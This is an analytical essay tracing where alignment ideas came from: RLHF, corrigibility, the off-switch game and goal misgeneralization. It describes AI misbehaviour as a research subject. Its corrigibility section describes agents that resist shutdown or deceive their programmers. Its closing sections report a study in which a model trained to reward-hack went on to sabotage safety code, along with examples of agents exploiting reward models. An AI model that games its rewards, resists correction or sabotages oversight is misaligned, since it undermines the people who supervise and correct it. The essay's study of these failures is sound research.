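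The new journal is meant to fill part of the gap. Jess Riedel, one of its two managing editors, had earlier compiled the database with Deibel. *An Alignment Journal: Coming Soon* gave priority to work that deserves closer scrutiny than a blog post gets but does not suit a machine-learning conference. The journal won't replace posts, though. Its editors intend to reject without review any interpretability results that report what someone found in a model but make no formal claim about what such findings can establish, a rule that would probably have excluded the original logit lens post.

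### How much should a post count?

In Kirchner and colleagues' original collection, forum posts make up 75% of the output if a post counts the same as a paper, and 23% if it counts as a tenth of one. With the papers the classifier added, those shares fall to 29% and 4%.

The weight matters most when one setting relies on posts much more than the others. Suppose that three groups had this output:

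| | Papers | Posts | Total, post = 1 | Total, post = 0.1 | Total, post = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | 50 | 30 | 80 | 53 | 50 |
| University group | 40 | 20 | 60 | 42 | 40 |
| Independent group | 10 | 300 | 310 | 40 | 10 |

The independent group is far ahead if posts get full weight and last if they get a weight of 0.1. It overtakes the university at a weight of about 0.11 and the lab at about 0.15, so a compiler could put it first or last by choosing between two weights that both seem reasonable.

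It is therefore better to count papers and posts separately, leaving out posts that only announce a paper. A compiler who needs a single total could estimate how much weight to give each post by asking researchers to judge how many posts in a random sample contain as much as a typical paper. A sample of 100 would be too small, because if 12 qualified, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 18%, a range that includes both points at which the ranking changes. Estimating the share to within two percentage points would take about 1,000 posts.

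## Where learning from human feedback came from

To learn where an idea began or who made it work, someone has to trace it back through its sources. Counts of papers and posts can't show this. The method OpenAI used to turn its language models into ChatGPT is a good test case, because people at universities and at labs both have a claim to it.

### How to trace an idea

The first step in tracing an idea is to state it precisely, since a vague idea has no identifiable origin. The next is to look for its earliest forms, using reference lists and old surveys as well as keywords, because the names of ideas change. The third is to separate three events that histories often merge: someone proposes the idea, someone shows that it works on a problem people care about, and many people start using it. The last is to record who contributed what to each event and where they worked.

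In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out actions and learns to choose those that earn the most reward. The reward is a number that normally comes from a formula written by the designer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the formula with people's judgements. In the best-known version, people compare examples of the agent's behaviour, a "reward model" learns to predict their preferences, and the agent uses those predictions as its reward during training.

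The date of origin depends on what counts as learning from human feedback. If any learning from human advice counts, the idea goes back at least to the 1990s, when researchers built an agent that could use advice written in a programming language, according to *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024). If people have to compare behaviours, the date is about 2011. If the agent has to be a language model, the date is 2019, and the credit goes to a lab instead of universities.

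*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the term RLHF to papers from 2021 and 2022, which used it for what academics had been calling preference-based reinforcement learning. Researchers often cite the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues as the founding work of RLHF, but it used the older name. Anyone who searches only for "RLHF" will miss the early academic work.

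### Academic work before 2017

In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) let a person watch an agent play Tetris and reward or punish its moves. The agent learned to predict these signals and chose the move it expected the trainer to like best, so it could keep playing after the trainer stopped responding. Some earlier systems had instead used such signals directly in ordinary reinforcement learning.

In a second paper, *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), Knox and Stone had nine people train Tetris agents and nineteen train agents to drive a simulated car out of a valley. At least a quarter of the trainers in each group couldn't program. With human feedback, the Tetris agents learned quickly and were clearing about 66 lines per game by the third game. Among the programs Knox and Stone found that learned without a trainer, the one that came closest cleared about 42 lines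 in its third game, but it had got worse by the fifth and never recovered. Other programs without a trainer ended up far better, clearing hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games.

Knox and Stone worked at the University of Texas at Austin, with funding from two US government agencies. They wanted to keep agents from making expensive mistakes, such as crashing a car while learning to drive, and to let people without technical training teach the agents. Their work supplied a central part of a method that alignment researchers later adopted, although concern about advanced AI had not motivated it.

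In earlier systems, human trainers gave each action a positive or negative signal. In 2011, two university groups independently proposed learning from preferences instead. One group, which included Fürnkranz and Park, ranked the actions available to an agent in a given situation. The other, in Paris, ranked whole stretches of behaviour. The Paris group was interested in robot swarms, where an expert may be unable to write a reward formula or demonstrate the right behaviour but can still tell which of two attempts is better.

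Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag developed the Paris version in *APRIL* (2012). The robot demonstrates a behaviour, the expert says whether it beats the best one so far, and the robot updates its estimate of what the expert wants and picks something new to try. It scores a behaviour by multiplying the share of time spent in each kind of situation by a learned weight, then adding the results. If driving freely has a weight of 1 and bumping into things has a weight of −2, a robot that drives freely 70% of the time and bumps into things 30% of the time scores 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. On two simulated problems, one of them scheduling cancer treatment, the method learned a competent strategy from a couple of dozen rankings.

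Also in 2012, Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli of Oregon State University used comparisons between short segments of behaviour, although a computer model stood in for the human judge. *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, 2016) removed the need for a model of the agent's surroundings. By December 2016 there was enough of this research for Wirth, Akrour and colleagues to submit a long review, *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2017). The survey gives reward hacking as one reason to learn from preferences, citing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so university researchers were also taking up ideas from the labs.

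### The 2017 demonstration

Christiano had been writing about training AI on human evaluations since 2015. He later recalled that most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought the idea impractical because human judgements cost too much. When he joined OpenAI full-time, he considered using judgements generated by a program, but Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that judgements from real people would be more convincing.

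Christiano and colleagues trained two neural networks together. One controlled the agent and the other, the reward model, estimated how much a person would like what the agent did. The video clips that people compared lasted one or two seconds. If the reward model gives two clips total rewards of $r_1$ and $r_2$, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{\exp(r_1)}{\exp(r_1) + \exp(r_2)}$$

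With rewards of 2 and 1, this is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 12 and 11 give the same result. Training adjusts the reward model to raise the probability of the choices people made. Because people sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious, Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random, which lowers the 73% to about 71%. The formula comes from a 1952 statistics paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, and chess ratings use the same principle.

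The tests covered eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The Atari agents used 5,500 comparisons per game and had more mixed results. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback beat the standard algorithm because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward formula, from 900 comparisons made in under an hour.

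Christiano and colleagues described their basic approach as the same as that of Akrour's group and said they had collected feedback much as Wilson's group had. They claimed scale as their new contribution. Akrour's experiments had used simple tasks and hand-designed features, whereas the 2017 agents learned from raw game images or controlled robots with dozens of moving parts. Christiano's group used about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's, but less than ten times as much human time, because people can judge a short clip quickly.

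The scale was still modest. By the paper's estimate, an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage. A university could easily have paid for that, although the estimate leaves out salaries and failed attempts. Three months later, *Deep TAMER* (2017), which Stone co-wrote, extended his earlier method to deep neural networks. Nine people each spent 15 minutes training an agent to play Atari bowling, and every agent matched or beat its trainer's own average score. Although this was only one game, people outside the AI labs could evidently combine human feedback with deep learning too.

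### From video games to assistants

OpenAI's move to language took longer than Christiano had planned. A prototype he built with Alec Radford in mid-2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined that year and was even more convinced that language was the right subject, started a larger team in 2018.

That team's first results came in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019). They took a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and had people choose the best of four pieces of text. To stop the model from drifting into nonsense that happened to please the reward model, they subtracted a penalty from the reward:

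$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $r$ the reward model's score. The fraction compares the answer's probability under the model in training, $\pi$, with its probability under the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to make GPT-2 write more cheerfully or descriptively. Summarising took 60,000 comparisons, and even then the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. The judges liked these summaries, but Ziegler and colleagues suspected the judges were relying on quick checks that copied text would easily pass.

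Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) supervised their judges more closely for *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* and collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on this feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, they did so 43% of the time. The paper also found a limit to the method, because people's ratings rose at first and then fell as training pushed harder for a high score from the reward model.

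InstructGPT extended the method from a single task to whatever OpenAI's customers asked for. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes three stages. First, about 40 contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts for the model to imitate. They then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI used these rankings to train the reward model. Finally, OpenAI trained the model on 31,000 more prompts, using the reward model to score its answers. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Many of the prompts came from users of OpenAI's commercial service, and a university group could not have obtained these for itself.

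Anthropic's research partly continued OpenAI's, since Amodei and Tom Brown, who had co-written the 2017 paper, had left to help found the company. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. It also reported that models learned graded judgements of quality better from ranked examples than from good examples alone. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues trained models of up to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers chatted with the models and chose between pairs of replies, and in separate sessions they tried to provoke harmful answers. The researchers retrained the models on new comparisons about once a week.

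*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human judgements of harmfulness with a model's. The model first criticised and rewrote its answers according to principles from a short written list, then trained on the rewritten versions. In the second stage, a model chose the less harmful of two answers by applying one of the principles, and the reward model learned from these choices. People still compared answers for helpfulness. The resulting assistant was less harmful than one trained on human feedback alone, and it more often explained its objection to a request instead of dodging it.

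### A simplification from Stanford

By 2023 the standard procedure needed a separate reward model and a reinforcement learning algorithm that was expensive and hard to tune. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), at Stanford, showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) that developers could do without both. They started from the penalised reward that Ziegler and colleagues had used. The model that maximises it on average has a known form:

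$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

$Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one. Nobody can calculate it in practice, because there are too many possible answers. But the equation also works backwards and gives the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

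The comparison formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Two answers to the same prompt share the same $Z(x)$, so it cancels. The difference then depends only on the probabilities that the old and new models give the two answers, so a developer can adjust the new model directly until it predicts people's choices.

For example, suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other. The two answers' implied rewards are 0.5 × log 2 and −0.5 × log 2, a difference of log 2. The predicted chance that a person prefers the first answer is then 2 / (2 + 1), or two-thirds.

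Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to about 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, its Reddit summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the standard reinforcement learning method. Developers of open models adopted DPO within months, Meta used it for Llama 3 in 2024, and OpenAI began offering it to customers for adapting its models. But the Stanford group took the human comparisons for its summarising and dialogue experiments from datasets that OpenAI and Anthropic had released.

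The contributions line up as follows:

| What was new | Who supplied it | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| A learned model of a trainer's approval | Knox and Stone, 2008 | University |
| Preferences in place of numerical rewards | Two groups, 2011 | Universities |
| Comparisons of short segments | Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | University |
| Deep networks and paid non-expert judges | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Labs |
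| Language models | Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Lab |
| Training on customers' requests | Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Lab |
| Judgements of harm made by an AI model | Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Lab |
| No separate reward model | Rafailov and colleagues, 2023 | University |

Academics proposed the idea, labs demonstrated it at scale and brought it into wide use, and academics then simplified it. Naming a single inventor means deciding which of these contributions mattered most. There is less reason to credit the theory of reward uncertainty developed at Berkeley's CHAI. Christiano and colleagues noted that their method could be seen as a special case of that theory, but they built on the earlier experiments with human feedback.

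Tracing a successful method back to its sources has its own bias. It favors the earlier work that most resembles the method and leaves out equally good ideas that led elsewhere. It also depends on authors acknowledging their sources as fully as Christiano and colleagues did.

### Did it help alignment?

In 2023 Christiano defended his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people evaluate what it does and train it to do what they rate highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble with very capable systems, whose actions people can't easily evaluate. But he argued that researchers would struggle to study those problems until someone had built the basic version. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other or help people judge other systems, also need a reward learned from scarce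 human judgements.

Oliver Habryka, who had announced the launch of the Alignment Forum, replied that RLHF had sped up commercial AI. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of investment. Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. In his view, training on well-written example conversations would have had nearly the same effect.

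OpenAI had released two models that seemed to offer a test, text-davinci-002, trained without reinforcement learning, and text-davinci-003, trained with it. Christiano considered the improvement modest. But another commenter pointed out that text-davinci-002 had apparently learned to imitate the outputs that human reviewers rated highest. Both models had learned from human feedback, so the comparison measures only what reinforcement learning added, and even that is uncertain because the training data may have differed. Habryka's counterexample was the erratic chatbot that Microsoft released for its Bing search engine in early 2023, but his claim that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF relied on an outsider's guess.

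Later experience supports Habryka's view of the method's value. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, still under revision in September 2026), Lambert recalls that many papers after ChatGPT proposed imitating good answers as a cheap substitute for RLHF. Developers repeatedly found that they couldn't easily do without RLHF and related methods. But a better model doesn't necessarily attract $10 billion in investment, and Lambert's evidence can't separate RLHF's effect on investors from that of ChatGPT's free, convenient website.

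The two were closer on the numbers than they first appeared. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano said he could probably accept that, and guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. Habryka thought the extra money would do perhaps three to five times as much harm as other AI investment, because more of it would go directly to building general AI. These figures were all guesses, and neither man could measure how much alignment research had gained in return.

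A third commenter tried to avoid the numbers by arguing that Christiano's work had either made no difference, because other people would have developed RLHF anyway, or sped up dangerous technology. Christiano answered that doing something sooner or differently also has effects, and that harms have to be weighed against benefits. His reply is convincing, since the commenter left out the possibility that the work also brought the benefits sooner.

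Critics also doubted that the method really aligns systems, because it rewards what people approve of, and people make mistakes. Kaufmann and colleagues describe two worries from earlier research, that an agent may learn to exploit errors in human judgement and that it may influence its teachers so that their feedback becomes easier to satisfy. The reward model can also be wrong. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, one agent playing the table-tennis game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so its rallies went on endlessly. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* retells Christiano's story of an OpenAI model that was rewarded for positive sentiment and steered every text towards a wedding party.

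People are less likely to spot an answer that is wrong but persuasive than an endless rally or an unexpected wedding. RLHF gives a model an incentive to produce such answers whenever its judges can't tell them from correct ones. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF* asked companies to disclose more about how they use RLHF so that auditors could look for such risks. Christiano had himself written that some outputs look fine but are bad. He and his critics disagreed mainly about whether RLHF makes those cases easier to study or easier to ignore.

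### Its place in training in 2025 and 2026

RLHF is now one stage in a longer process. Lambert divides what follows a language model's initial training into three kinds of further training. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers, which teaches it to respond to instructions. They then use RLHF, DPO and similar methods to fit it to human preferences, especially about style and tone, which are hard to specify. The newest kind is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's work, such as its answer to a mathematics problem, so developers don't have to learn a reward from people's opinions.

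Verifiable rewards have replaced RLHF for some tasks, but they only work where a program can check the answer. For advice, explanations and most conversation, developers still depend on preferences, though an AI model now often supplies them. Lambert warns that much of the leading research is hidden inside large technology companies, so outsiders can describe the general method more confidently than how much any one lab relies on human judges.

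## Where the theories of agents, goals and oversight came from

Learning from human feedback works only if people can tell good behaviour from bad and correct what they don't like. A more capable system might resist correction, pursue a goal that only looked right during training, or produce work its judges can't evaluate. Researchers studied these dangers before any system was capable enough to show them clearly, so much of the early work was mathematics and argument. Tracing that work means identifying who posed each problem, who proved something about it and who eventually ran an experiment.

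### MIRI's idealised agents

MIRI's researchers tried to work out how an ideal agent should reason, and looked for cases where the standard theories of rational choice fail. They wanted to understand these failures before anyone built a system that could deceive its programmers.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) asked in *Corrigibility* how to build an agent that lets people correct it. Three of the four authors worked at MIRI, and the fourth, Stuart Armstrong, was at FHI. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't pursue the goal afterwards. Soares and colleagues studied this conflict in a simple model where the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent should shut down if they press the button and otherwise carry on with its ordinary task. It should neither prevent them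 from pressing the button nor cause them to, and any machine it builds should obey the button too.

An obvious design rewards the agent for doing its task if nobody presses the shutdown button and for shutting down if somebody does. Soares and colleagues proved that this design fails unless the two rewards are close in value. The agent gains by blocking the button or deceiving the programmers if shutting down is worth too little, and by provoking them into pressing it if shutting down is worth too much.

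Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had imagined a person guarding an AI with a detonator, and proposed making the AI indifferent to whether the explosives went off. The 2015 paper tested a version of this idea. Let $U_N$ be the agent's score on its normal task, $U_S$ its score for shutting down and $a_1$ its first action. The combined score is

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f(a_1) & \text{if somebody presses it} \end{cases}$$

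$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}; a_1]$$

The correction $f$ gives the agent the same expected score whether or not the button is pressed, so it has no reason to give up any score to change the chance of a press. But it now behaves as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose its task scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the coin gives an expected score of 5. If the agent builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the no-press case scores 10. The correction raises the press case to 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. It also won't give up any score, however small, to make the machines it builds obey the button.

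The proofs are short, and according to *A pedagogical guide to corrigibility* the results follow directly from maximising expected utility. The proofs show how simple designs fail but don't solve the problem. MIRI presented corrigibility as a new problem area, and later researchers used the paper that way. Academic philosophers have extended its theorems. In *Shutdown seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) considered giving an AI the goal of shutting down, so that it would turn itself off if it escaped human control. Soares and colleagues had warned that such an agent would manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein thought this danger was less serious.

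MIRI's main positive result concerned mathematical uncertainty. Probability theory requires an ideal reasoner to be as sure of every provable mathematical statement as of 1 + 1 = 2, but real reasoners haven't had time to work out, say, the 87,653rd digit of pi. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) treated such a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. Their criterion for good reasoning is that no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

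This one condition rules out many mistakes. If a sentence's price swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a program could make unlimited money by buying low and selling high, so the price has to settle. If a sentence cost 30 cents and its negation 50, a program could buy both for 80 cents and collect a dollar. Garrabrant and colleagues, all at MIRI, proved that a computable algorithm satisfies the criterion. They also proved that any reasoner that satisfies it learns, for example, to assign a probability of about 10% to a very distant digit of pi being a 7, provided there is no quick way to predict the digits.

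Garrabrant and colleagues called their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm is extremely slow, and nobody can calculate in advance how long its probabilities will take to become reliable. A shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), presented the work to academic researchers who study knowledge and rationality. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls the method the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty. These uses are theoretical, and Garrabrant and colleagues never intended the algorithm for practical work.

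*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) has a broader scope but proves less. It first appeared as posts in late 2018, shortly before MIRI stopped publishing most of its results by default. It compares someone playing a video game with a robot that is part of the world it is trying to change. The player is outside the game, can hold all of it in mind and never has to think about his own brain. The robot is smaller than its world, is made of the same materials and can alter itself. The paper sorts the resulting difficulties into four areas: how such an agent chooses, how it models a world bigger than itself, how it builds a trustworthy successor, and how it keeps its own parts from working against it.

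One of their examples is an agent that has to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It searches for proofs about what it would get for each choice, takes the $5 if it finds a proof that this pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. Given enough time, it takes the $5, because Löb's theorem implies that it can prove that taking the $10 would bring $0. Taking the $5 makes that statement true, since in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. The same problem can arise in less artificial agents that know their own behaviour well enough to predict it, because they have to reason about actions they know they won't take.

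*Embedded Agency* mainly gave other researchers a list of problems. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to prove that some of the failures really occur. They studied AIXI, an idealised agent that Demski and Garrabrant had used as their example of an agent that stands outside its world. Hutter, who invented AIXI, was at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, and Wyeth was at the University of Waterloo. Their paper came more than six years after researchers at an independent group had posed the problem.

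### CHAI and the off-switch game

CHAI's researchers began with the idea that a machine should try to satisfy human preferences rather than pursue a fixed goal set by its designers. It should be uncertain what those preferences are and treat people's behaviour as evidence of them. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) expressed this as a game between a human and a robot in which both receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. Its four authors, all at Berkeley, published it about two months before the university announced CHAI.

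Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning relies on an expert who does the task well, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that doing the task well is not always the best way to teach it. In their example, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples. Working alone, the human would make two staples, worth 1.02. From that choice, a robot that began with no idea of $\theta$ would learn only that it was below 0.5, estimate it at 0.25 on average and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each item, worth 1.00, the robot can infer that the two are about equally valuable and make 50 of each, worth 50. The human's own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more.

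The paper also proved that the robot can play optimally by tracking only the present situation and its probabilities for $\theta$, without remembering the whole history. That makes the game much easier to solve, though still hard. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced an algorithm for larger games and applied it to cooking. In the cooking game, the human sometimes waits deliberately, because picking up an ingredient too soon could mislead the robot. The researchers still considered themselves far from solving the problem in the real world.

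The same four people applied the idea to MIRI's shutdown problem. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, gave a robot three choices: act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide. Pieter Abbeel, one of the authors, now listed OpenAI as well as Berkeley. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which:

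| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is harmful (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the human | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring is worth 4 more than the next best choice, because the human stops the action exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general result. If $U_a$ is the action's value to a rational human who knows it, the advantage of deferring is

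$$\Delta = \min\{E[U_a \mid U_a > 0]\,P(U_a > 0),\; E[-U_a \mid U_a < 0]\,P(U_a < 0)\}$$

In the example, this value is the smaller of 6 and 4. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly. The 2015 shutdown paper had got no further than an indifferent agent. Here the robot has a reason to leave the switch alone, because it can learn from the human's decision.

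The result depends on people making good decisions. Suppose the human makes the wrong call with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad, and the robot gives the action a probability $p$ of being good. Deferring is then worth $10p - 10e$ and acting is worth $20p - 10$, so deferring is better than acting only if

$$e < 1 - p$$

The robot defers to a human only if the human is wrong less often than the robot expects to be. If the robot is 60% sure it is right ($p = 0.6$), the human must err less than 40% of the time, and if it is 99% sure ($p = 0.99$), less than 1% of the time.

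Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accepted this and thought it was sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery school shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Their analysis of human error assumed bell-shaped uncertainty and a particular pattern of mistakes, in which people err less when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which grew out of a workshop in MIRI's MIRIx programme, called such assumptions "typically not realistic". It solved the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

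A more serious objection is that the robot's model of human preferences may be wrong. Soares and colleagues had raised it in 2015, before the off-switch game existed. They imagined designers who tell a machine to maximise people's inner satisfaction but leave it uncertain about what satisfies them. The machine would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. Its uncertainty about which drug to use would not make it defer, because the mistake is in the instructions for resolving that uncertainty. The benefit of deferring also shrinks as the robot learns, falling from 4 to 0.1 at $p = 0.99$, yet people most need to stop a robot that has reached that confidence through a bad model.

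Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) gave examples in which a programmer's error about the possible rewards removes the robot's reason to obey a shutdown command. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had left the problem of wrong models to future work, but they advised designers to represent uncertainty accurately, since an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is of little use. Smitha Milli and others at Berkeley went further in *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017), where they looked for ways a robot could detect that its model was wrong and suggested that robots should err on the side of obedience.

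These replies answer only part of the objection, because a robot can detect only the kinds of error its designers thought to check for. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) weakened the original result further by showing that if the human and robot each see only part of the situation, the robot may do better by acting without permission, even when the human is perfectly rational. The off-switch game is therefore best read as a precise account of the demanding conditions under which uncertainty makes a machine defer.

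### From a thought experiment to CoinRun

The shutdown and off-switch models begin with an agent whose objective the designers have chosen. Training a neural network doesn't guarantee that it will have the objective its designers chose. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) considered what happens if training produces a network that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. They called such a network a mesa-optimiser. The outer alignment problem is making the training objective match what people want, and the inner alignment problem is making the network's own objective match the training objective.

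Hubinger and colleagues illustrated the difference with an agent that learns to reach doors in a maze. If every door in training is red, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, an agent that learned to reach red things will skilfully navigate to the red objects instead of the doors. They compared this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced people who may decide not to have children, but warned that the comparison would not hold up under close scrutiny.

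The idea had a history at MIRI. Earlier writers had discussed "optimization daemons", a term that Hubinger and colleagues wanted to replace because it made the programs sound human. *Embedded Agency* had warned that a search could accidentally produce another optimiser, and Garrabrant co-wrote both that work and the paper with Hubinger. MIRI supported the research, but its staff did not write all of it. Hubinger joined MIRI later in 2019, Vladimir Mikulik went to DeepMind, and Joar Skalse went on to doctoral research at Oxford. Hubinger and colleagues thanked Christiano (then at OpenAI), Jan Leike (DeepMind), and Armstrong and Toby Ord (both FHI), among others, for comments. The paper's title page gives no affiliations, which makes it hard to include in a count by affiliation.

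*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first experiments designed to show an agent keeping its skills while pursuing the wrong goal. The project began at AI Safety Camp, a volunteer-run research programme. The paper lists its authors at Cambridge, Tübingen, Edinburgh and DeepMind, except for Jack Koch, who has no listed institution.

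Their best-known test used CoinRun, a simple video game from OpenAI. The agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end in training, but the researchers then moved it to random places. The agent still crossed the levels competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. It had apparently learned to go right, which had earned the same reward during training.

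Putting the coin in random places in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Even an agent trained without this change picked up the coin somewhat more often than one that couldn't see it, so it hadn't learned to ignore coins completely. In another test, the researchers trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour mattered more than shape for this agent. Langosco and colleagues credited an earlier proposal by Hubinger for a related maze test, in which an agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept going to that corner after the cheese had moved.

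Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the CoinRun experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and got the same result. When they spread the coins over the last 20% of each training level, the agent learned to find coins anywhere. They also tested a language model, Gopher, on sums with unknown quantities. Every example it saw had two unknowns, so it had to ask for their values before answering. When given a sum with no unknowns, it still asked an unnecessary question. Langosco's mostly academic team had demonstrated the effect and called it "objective robustness failure", but the finished version of their paper adopted the DeepMind group's term, "goal misgeneralization".

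These experiments support the red-door prediction, but they don't show that the agents were mesa-optimisers. Hubinger and colleagues defined a mesa-optimiser as a system that internally searches through possibilities such as plans, and an agent can run to the right without doing so. Langosco and colleagues measured behaviour, and called an agent goal-directed if its path fitted the pursuit of some reward better than it fitted a policy with no goal.

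More varied training fixes the problem only if designers can guess which accidental pattern the agent will learn. *CoinRun* (2023), from a company that Armstrong co-founded after his time at FHI, tried to avoid the need to guess. The agent trained on levels with the coin at the end, then kept learning on the altered levels without seeing any rewards there. The researchers claimed that it learned to pursue the coin. Success in one game doesn't show that the method works in settings where the possible goals are harder to list.

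Anthropic researchers, including Hubinger, tested a related idea on a language model in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025). They gave the model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training process where the cheats worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways nobody had rewarded. When researchers asked it to work on code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting removed most of the wider misbehaviour, although the model still cheated.

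This result is much closer to a practical danger than the missed coin in CoinRun. It is also less natural than the paper's title suggests, because the researchers had taught the model about the cheats. Both results show that training can spread unwanted behaviour to new situations, but neither shows what objective, if any, the network represents. An outside group could have run CoinRun on OpenAI's free software, but only Anthropic's staff and partners could use the company's production training tasks.

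### Judging systems that know more than their judges

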